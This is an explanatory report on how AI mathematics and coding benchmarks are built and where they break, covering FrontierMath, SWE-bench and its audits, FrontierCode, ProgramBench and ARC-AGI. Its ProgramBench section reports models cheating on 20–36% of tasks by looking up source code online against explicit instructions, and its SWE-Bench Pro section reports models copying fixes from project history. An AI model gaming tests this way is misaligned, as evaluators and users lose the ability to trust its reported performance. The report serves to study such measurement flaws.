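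The International Mathematical Olympiad requires proofs, so graders can't simply check answers against a key. It has six problems worth 7 points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took days to solve some of them. Students get two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems in ordinary language and worked within the students' time limit. Both scored 35 points, the minimum for gold.

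Checking those proofs required experts, and the Olympiad already had official judges. Epoch AI points out that people had refined this way of marking over decades, and that using it for Google's solutions went so smoothly that hardly anyone remarked on how unusual it was for a benchmark. The Olympiad also provided rules for partial credit and a human baseline of several hundred contestants who sat the same paper. OpenAI used the same marking scheme but had three former medallists mark its solutions instead of the official judges.

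The drawback of this method is that the exam is held only once a year and is very short. Google's and OpenAI's models each got full marks on the same five problems and nothing on the sixth, so the contest did not show which was better. The gold-medal performance also did not carry over to harder material. In *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch AI tested the public version of Google's medal-winning model on FrontierMath, and it scored 29% on the main set and 10% on the hardest problems.

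### FrontierMath

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, the leading models had nearly perfect scores on GSM8K and MATH, but Epoch AI reported that they solved less than 2% of the new problems. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them private. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

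FrontierMath, however, still checks submissions against known answers. The model can reason and run code at length, but it submits a short program that returns the answer, often a single whole number. A model that guesses the right pattern therefore gets the same credit as one that could prove it.

The early scores were hard to interpret for other reasons. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI got 32% from its o3-mini model with its own setup, while Epoch AI measured 11%. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 held back. It therefore solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 11% of those it had. Memorisation would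 produce the opposite pattern, but these rates are based on very few problems.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | about 75% | Corrected |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The Decoder reported the January score in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and the two mid-2026 scores in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

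Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. In Tier 4, the update corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Some of the jump from 31% to 75% therefore comes from these corrections, but the table can't show how much.

The errors also change what an earlier finding meant. In 2025 Epoch AI pooled more than a hundred runs of many models and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* based the conclusion in its title on this figure and an assumed error rate of about 10%. But the later review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If that is right, a model that never reproduced a wrong answer could have scored at most about 67%, and the pooled runs had already solved something like 85% of the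 sound problems. The models' apparent limit was probably due in large part to errors in the problems.

I'd expect nobody to have noticed this easily.

Finding a wrong answer at this level takes about as much skill as solving the problem. Epoch AI used AI systems to flag suspect answers before people reviewed them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls Tier 4 saturated. A score of 97.6% means solving 40 of the 41 private problems left after the correction. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes the moment as the "end of one era, start of another" in the same announcement.

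### Unsolved problems with checkable answers

Epoch AI had begun preparing for that moment in early 2026 with a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, which now consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Nobody can write an answer key for these, but as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains, some answers are very hard to find but easy to check.

One of the problems is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The number of ways to fill the grid has more than 130,000 digits, so no computer could try them all. But a program can check a proposed grid in a moment, because it only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows.

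Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number. No program can check infinitely many cases, so the model must submit an algorithm. The checking program then runs it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a brute-force search. Success is strong evidence of a general method, but not proof.

This design restricts the mathematics the benchmark can cover. Solving most open problems requires proving a general statement, and a checking program can't confirm that an object does not exist. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution the program could accept. The checking programs can also be wrong. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because it no longer trusted the programs to recognise correct solutions.

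Epoch AI grades the problems in this benchmark in four tiers of importance and reports which kinds AI has solved. It does not report percentage scores, for three reasons. Once somebody solves a problem, the solution becomes public and Epoch AI retires the problem, so later models never face the same set. The highest achievable score is unknown, because some of the problems may be impossible. A percentage would also count a problem that interests a few specialists the same as a breakthrough that most mathematicians would want to hear about.

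Counting the solutions has also been awkward. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that AI had settled a conjecture its proposer had been unable to prove since 2019. Epoch AI later dropped the problem as not important enough. It had rated the problems in advance partly to avoid raising its standards after AI met them, so downgrading this one after it was solved is uncomfortable, even if the judgement was right.

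In August 2026 the change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* recorded solutions to two of the 50 problems then in the set. Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which three people and Claude had found. It credited humans with a polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23, although one of the authors said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. In September Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label, applied it to several problems, and suggested counting these as AI solutions in analyses that require a choice between human and AI. A result like the polynomial could therefore go from being counted as a human solution to being counted as an AI solution within five weeks, without any new mathematics.

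### Proofs that a program can check

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI launched in September 2026, returns to a percentage score. It has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing such problems, chose them for difficulty and interest. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. False conjectures are still fair tasks because the model can disprove them.

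In the first run, each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved a total of 17 by 29 October, many through a mass release of proofs by OpenAI. To compare future models fairly, Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends, but each exclusion shrinks the set.

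Writing a proof in Lean adds work that has little to do with finding its main idea. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on how many pairs of points can lie at the same distance, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) accepts that the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason.

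### The expert ceiling after autumn 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published a Lean version alongside the proof (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the event to the moment when a computer's unexpected move stunned professional Go players.

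Mathematics tests used to be limited to questions that experts could answer, because experts had to write the answer key. Lean can check a proof automatically, so a model can now get credit for a result that no person knew. People still have to state the problem correctly, because a valid proof of the wrong statement does not solve the problem.

The proofs also make the human baseline less useful. On a set of open problems, that baseline is zero at publication because nobody has solved any of them yet. A model that solves 3% of them has done something experts had not, but it has also failed on the other 97%. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls frontier systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. A system can be superhuman in this sense and still score low, because people also fail at nearly all such problems.

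The Riemann proof is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Earlier failures would also have been a poor guide to this result. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt on the same problem that still made progress on a related question.

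### What is left to measure

Announcements of famous proofs give little information about how often models succeed or how much success costs. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that companies announce successes but keep quiet about failures, so readers can't work out the success rate. A benchmark can provide both the success rate and the cost.

After the official run, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts at the Erdős problems with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five problems, and each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384. The whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, because most of the money went on failed attempts.

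The repeated attempts also show that the model's reliability varied between problems. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four, but it settled two others in only one of three attempts each. With a single attempt per problem, the benchmark would often have recorded those two as unsolved. Most of the problems the model never solved had two to five attempts, which is too few to rule out an occasional success.

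First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, tests reliability differently. It uses research problems whose authors have solved them but not published the solutions. Its third round, in October 2026, took points off for wrong answers, which rewards a system for recognising when it has no proof. The best system, a scaffold called ProofCouncil built on GPT-6 Astra, solved 9 of 10 problems for $1,888. Astra alone solved 7 for $36, so the two additional solutions raised the cost about fiftyfold. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so the correctness score is already close to its ceiling.

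A success rate depends on which problems are chosen. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October release of 372 results from about 4,000 open problems, a rate of 9%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given 45%, but for a different set of problems, so the lower figure need not mean a weaker model. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

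People chose the problems in all these tests, so the tests don't measure whether a model can find a question worth asking. Burnham says on Epoch AI's podcast that AI systems were not very good at proposing problems for the Open Problems set, where each problem had to be unsolved, interesting and checkable. A test of that ability would need human judges, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem is interesting.

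Judging exposition also requires human readers. First Proof's thirty reviewers judged only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions to have adequate citations, and they gave a third of ProofCouncil's responses a negative average score for writing. The extreme case is the Riemann proof, about 17 million lines of Lean that passed independent checks within days. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) recounts that when Alpöge tried to produce a version for people to read, it ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop."

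## SWE-bench and its successors: coding tests with broken tasks

Coding benchmarks also use programs to mark answers, but here the program runs the model's code. A unit test is a short program that runs part of a larger one and compares the result with the expected result. Unit tests can in principle accept any correct solution, including one that nobody has thought of, but many reject correct code or accept bad code. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew support from two of the most widely used coding benchmarks, largely for this reason.

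### From short exercises to real bug reports

OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises, in 2021. Each exercise gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, such as reporting whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given distance. The model writes the function, and unit tests check it. OpenAI's first coding model solved 29% of the exercises, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 92% in June 2024.

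Exposure to similar code in training probably contributed to the rise. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Jatin Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of HumanEval and a similar set of exercises. The study found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the exercises most like their training data and those least like it.

Even a genuine score of 92% would have been little evidence that a model could do a programmer's job, which mostly consists of changing large programs that other people wrote. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from that kind of work. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users report bugs or request features by opening issues. Somebody then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve.

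SWE-bench began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Its creators selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

The model receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code. It doesn't see the tests. It succeeds only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the project's other tests still pass. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the project has 438,000 lines of code, and the human fix changed about 33 lines.

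Claude 2 scored highest in the first results, solving 1.96% of the tasks. Scores were low partly because the models couldn't explore a project themselves. A simple search program chose which files to show them, and in almost half of the tasks it found none of the files that the real fix had changed. When given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%. Better scaffolds, the software that runs around a model, made a much larger difference. GPT-4's score on an easier subset of 300 tasks ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

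SWE-bench took little work to build for its size, because the issues, fixes and tests already existed. But the people who wrote the tests knew the fix and wanted to check that particular change. They had no reason to make the tests accept other correct solutions.

### Filtering by hand

In one SWE-bench task, the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores a setting called "copy". A programmer might make the setting work or remove it, but the hidden test requires a warning that the setting will be removed, in the exact words the developers agreed on in a discussion the model can't see.

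OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the SWE-bench tasks for flaws. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings. This process flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems. It released 500 of the rest in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

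GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the Verified set, about double its 16% on the original. Some of the gain came from easier tasks. The developers had estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the Verified set (45 of 500). But scores also rose when OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as would be expected if the filter had removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

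The announcement also warned that training data taken from the internet probably included the tasks, since they came from public projects. Even so, model announcements routinely included SWE-bench Verified scores for the next eighteen months.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the problems. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

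In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow because they required the solution to be written in a particular way. One task was to fix pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, because it ignored the type labels in the code. The human fix included a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name even though the issue never mentions it. A model could fix the diagrams and still fail, because the tests would crash before checking any of them.

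Another 26 problems had tests that checked for things the task had not asked for. One task was to fix a function in the mathematics library SymPy that missed zero as a solution to certain equations. The original pull request had also fixed two other issues with the same function, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the requested issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 problems had various other faults.

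The 59.4% figure covers only the problems the engineers examined, which were those a strong model kept failing, where flaws are likely to be concentrated. The 82 flawed problems they found make up 16.4% of the full 500. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark.

A system that can't pass any of those 82 can solve at most 418 tasks, or 83.6%. The best model, at 80.9%, would have had less than 3 points left to gain. It would have solved about 97% of the sound tasks, and flawed tests would have caused roughly 82 of its 95 failures. In 2024, when GPT-4o failed 334 of the tasks, the same 82 could have explained at most a quarter of its failures.

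A score above 84% would be suspect, because the system would have to meet requirements that nobody had told it about. It could guess some of them, as someone who knew the project's conventions well might guess the name `get_annotation`. Over dozens of tasks, though, it is more likely to have remembered the original fixes. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, later described models as reaching nearly 100% on the SWE-bench tests and gave leaked problems as a possible reason.

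Scores below 84% can also include flawed tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Suppose a model scores 80% and 31 of its 400 solved tasks are flawed. It has then solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%. Another model that scores 80% without solving any flawed tasks has solved 400 of the 418, or 96%. The second model is clearly better at programming, but both have the same benchmark score.

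### What the models remembered

One of the 31 tasks comes from the web framework Django. The task's tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that this option was perhaps added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. The model was working on a copy of the code from before that change, so it was using knowledge of later versions.

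To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark's tasks: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the original fixes and 15 turns per task to draw out details. Where the evidence of contamination looked strongest, a separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

All three models produced such details, though some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. Gemini, given only a task's identification number, recited much of the task description and the fix, including the line numbers, which would be hard to explain unless it had trained on the material. GPT-5.2, shown a fragment of the issue, produced the new condition from a Django fix. It placed the condition several lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another name, although OpenAI calls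 this the exact fix. Opus 4.5 quoted code that the fix had deleted, including a comment. Those lines would appear in any copy of the project from before the fix, including the one the model gets during the test.

The examples show that models from three companies had seen at least some of the material, but not how many points this added to any model's score. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but doesn't say how much more likely. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

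### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. Its tasks are longer than SWE-bench's and come from private as well as public projects, but the method is similar. Each task is based on a real change from a project's history, and the model is graded with tests that accompanied that change. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter analyzed the 731 tasks, their tests and models' failed attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews.

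In the first review, AI agents inspected each project, ran its tests and looked at how models had failed, repeating this several times per task. A researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers judged each task, reading the description, tests and original fix before the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

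The two reviews weren't fully independent, since both started from the same flagged tasks and the engineers could consult the pipeline's analysis. Neither covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so some of those may also be broken.

Some of the faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports on a task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary whose description specifies a single space but whose hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

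The ceiling is higher than 70% because some of the faults raise scores. In these tasks, the tests check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the whole benchmark. About 25% of tasks therefore have faults that mostly count against correct solutions, and a model that can't pass any of them could score at most roughly 75%. The best score was already higher, at 80.3%.

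Lucky guesses and copying may each explain some of the excess. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents because some models were finding the correct solution in the project's stored history of changes. Such copying differs from contamination because a model can do it without having seen the task in training.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after making it. This time it named no replacement and asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

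### The timing, and the case for audit trails

OpenAI published the audit on 8 July and launched GPT-5.6 a day later. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) shows the new model far behind Anthropic's on SWE-Bench Pro. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.6*, suggested that this might help explain why OpenAI published the audit when it did. The Decoder had raised a similar possibility in February, pointing out that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are. Scale AI does not appear to have published a reply to the audit.

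Artificial Analysis had replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve. DeepSWE has 113 tasks in five programming languages. People wrote the tasks and their tests specifically for the benchmark, so no solution appears in any project's history. One task is to add a step size to list slicing in ABS, a small programming language. The solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the instructions are shorter. OpenAI's launch table has scores on both benchmarks.

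| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.4% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 11.8% |

OpenAI's new model leads Fable 5 by 3 points on DeepSWE but trails it by 15 on another test, so the choice of test matters to OpenAI. The DeepSWE lead is weak evidence that the model is better, because the test has only 113 tasks and chance alone could produce a gap of about 12 points.

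The case against SWE-Bench Pro doesn't depend on OpenAI's motive. Anyone can read a public task and see that the description and the test differ by a space. Artificial Analysis, which sells no model of its own, had rejected the benchmark three weeks earlier for a different reason. OpenAI also published its own poor score the day after the audit.

But the audit also doesn't show that broken tasks explain Fable 5's lead of about 113 tasks. The 200 to 249 broken tasks could in principle account for all of that lead, or for none of it, since every model faces the same faulty tests. Scoring both models again on only the sound tasks would show how much of the lead remains. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this from the published audit, because the company released its totals without identifying the tasks it had judged to be broken.

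Ganhotra makes the same complaint about both audits and proposes that the whole field require an audit trail for every leaderboard. Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what was done to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The score on any cleaner part of the benchmark would have to appear next to the headline score.

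The companies already have some of this information. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI put an asterisk about evidence of memorization on the SWE-Bench Pro score in its GPT-5.5 announcement, and that Anthropic stated in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 announcement that its checks had flagged some problems in three SWE-bench tests. Both companies still published the scores. Ganhotra wants the rule to cover companies' internal benchmarks as well, such as Expert-SWE, on which OpenAI reported results for its own models without describing the tasks.

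If a benchmark is still in use, the proposed public list of everything its hidden tests require would help the next generation of models pass them. This hardly matters for SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, since their tests are already public. An outside auditor could see a private benchmark's tasks without publishing them, but readers would then have to trust the auditor.

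### Would a maintainer merge it?

Better tests would still leave out much of what programmers care about. Code can work but be hard to read, duplicate something the project already has, or make the next change harder. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers could object that a change didn't work, broke something else, or was poor code. They would not have merged many of the pull requests that passed the benchmark's tests.

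A rejection in such a review is less serious than a failed test, because maintainers often ask human contributors for changes too, and a contributor can then revise the work. Still, the result shows that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model could close 60% of issues without help.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source developers, mostly about projects they maintain themselves. Each task took over 40 hours to create, so the full set took at least 6,000 hours of expert work, compared with almost none for SWE-bench.

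For each task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks some as blockers, meaning the maintainer would reject code that failed one. A solution that misses a blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many of the other criteria it meets, weighted by importance. Ordinary unit tests cover some criteria. Another check runs the model's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. An AI judge assesses style and readability.

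FrontierCode also addresses the `get_annotation` problem. When a correct solution uses different names or wording from the reference, an AI model adapts the tests to fit before they run. The tests should then reject fewer correct solutions, but the score depends on that model's judgement. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe the figure in one place as covering wrong solutions accepted and in another as also covering correct solutions rejected. Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't easily check the figure.

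One task asks for a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, but the maintainer had made this a reason to reject a solution, because the first line would be separated from the rest if somebody later changed where the function sends its text. The objection is reasonable, but scoring the solution zero for it is a strict reading of "mergeable".

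The example also shows that FrontierCode comes close to having what OpenAI's engineers counted as a defect. Both benchmarks fail models for breaking requirements that the instructions don't state, but they differ in whether a competent newcomer could work out the requirement from the code. A careful programmer might see why half a warning shouldn't bypass the new function, but nobody could infer the name `get_annotation`. The measurement therefore depends partly on the maintainer's judgement of what can be inferred.

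The best model, Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks in June 2026 and 51.8% on all 150. By October the leading models' scores were converging on a revised version, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced it with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the old version to 45.5% on the new one, GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between Opus and Kimi grew from 10 points to 28.

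The new version puts more weight on thoroughness. If the instructions describe a bug and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part of the program, the model should fix both. Cognition contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that specifies nearly everything, including a required speed-up of 5,000 times. SWE-bench treated merged fixes as correct by definition, but in 80% of the new FrontierCode tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. In one case, an auditing agent found a security hole in the merged code.

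### Rebuilding whole programs

John Yang and Ofir Press, two of SWE-bench's creators, also worked on *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), which does not use bug reports. It gives the model user documentation and a finished program, which the model can run but not read. The model has to write a new program that behaves the same way, in any programming language and with any internal design. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, and the database SQLite.

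An AI agent wrote the tests by trying out the original program and recording what it did. The tests check only behaviour, so they can't require a particular function name. Unstated requirements are also less of a problem, because the model being tested can run the original program with the same input and see what should happen. The researchers checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command missing from the documentation.

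None of the nine models tested in May 2026 fully rebuilt any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. All nine are older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so these scores probably understate what the best current models can do.

A score of zero also depends heavily on the rule that a program must pass every test. The median program has 770 tests. If errors were independent, a model with a 99% chance of passing each test would pass them all only about once in 2,300 attempts. At 99.9%, it would succeed 46% of the time. Real errors cluster, which makes complete success more likely, but a small gain in reliability could still cause a sudden jump in the headline score. Yang and colleagues also report the share of tests passed, but warn that it doesn't reliably track how much of a program works.

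The programs are public, so models may have memorized their source code. To test this, the researchers made models use a different programming language from the original. The two Opus models did clearly worse, as they would if they had relied partly on memory, but all three GPT models improved by about 4 points. The constraint pushed models towards Python, which may suit some of them better.

The official test runs offline because models cheated when they had internet access. The three stronger models tested with a connection cheated on 20% to 36% of tasks, usually by looking up the source code, even though they had been explicitly told not to. Those rates come from a majority vote of nine AI judges, whose verdicts were split on 40% to 57% of the tasks.

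ProgramBench gives no credit for readable code, and the models tended to put everything into a single file with long functions. A program could pass all the tests even if no FrontierCode maintainer would accept its code. To repair the tests, the company Vetto has already released *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks with additional checks for duplicated tests, unfair requirements and ways to cheat.

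## ARC-AGI: puzzles redesigned each time models learn them

A model can score higher on coding tests built from public projects by remembering the original code. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published ARC-AGI, a test designed so that remembering wouldn't help. He and his colleagues have since redesigned it twice, and another version is on the way.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

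In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill at almost any fixed task with enough training data or the right built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. If two systems reach the same level at an unfamiliar task, the one that needed less practice and less prior knowledge is more intelligent.

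He turned this definition into a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grids have green lines on a black background, and in the second grids every black area enclosed by the green lines has turned yellow. Most people see this within seconds, but to solve the puzzle they also have to colour every cell of the new grid correctly.

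The format is meant to equalise practice and prior knowledge. Everyone gets the same few examples of each rule, and each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering one puzzle's answer doesn't solve another. The puzzles need no language or schooling, only basic notions such as an object or being inside a shape.

But the score only counts solved puzzles. It doesn't record how much training or computing a system needed before it could solve them, which is what matters under Chollet's definition.

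### Five years of low scores

The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did much worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reposted. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers scaled up their base models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score by any method stayed around 34% for most of that time.

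Scores rose quickly in 2024. The best competition entry reached 55.5%, and test-time training, in which a model trains on a puzzle's own examples before answering, proved especially effective. In December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, but these scores come from 100 private ones, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize foundation to run the tests.

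In the second result, o3 solved about 12 more puzzles using 172 times as much computing. The higher score is hard to call a sign of greater intelligence under Chollet's definition. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore plots each score against the cost per task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

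The foundation later described ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark of its time to pinpoint the arrival of reasoning models. That seems too strong, since o1 had already made large gains on GPQA and competition mathematics. But the ARC result was easier to interpret. Making models bigger had barely helped on these puzzles, so the jump probably came from the new method.

### ARC-AGI-2 and training on lookalikes

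ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but harder rules. Solving a puzzle may require applying several rules in order, or treating a shape as a symbol for something else. More than 400 untrained people helped confirm that humans could solve every puzzle. They took about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. In May 2025, o3 scored 3% on it.

That year's competition winner, a team from NVIDIA, scored 24% with a small model trained on machine-made puzzles, at $0.20 per task according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, four teams passed 85%, the foundation's threshold for its grand prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a top score of 91.25%.

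Some of this progress probably came from practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduced the third version, describes how a developer could set up such practice deliberately. A model writes new puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of these puzzles, a private test puzzle may closely resemble one the model has already solved, even if no private puzzle leaked.

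The foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. Gemini had clearly seen ARC material. This is weak evidence of anything worse, because anyone may use the public training puzzles and knowing the colour code doesn't solve a puzzle.

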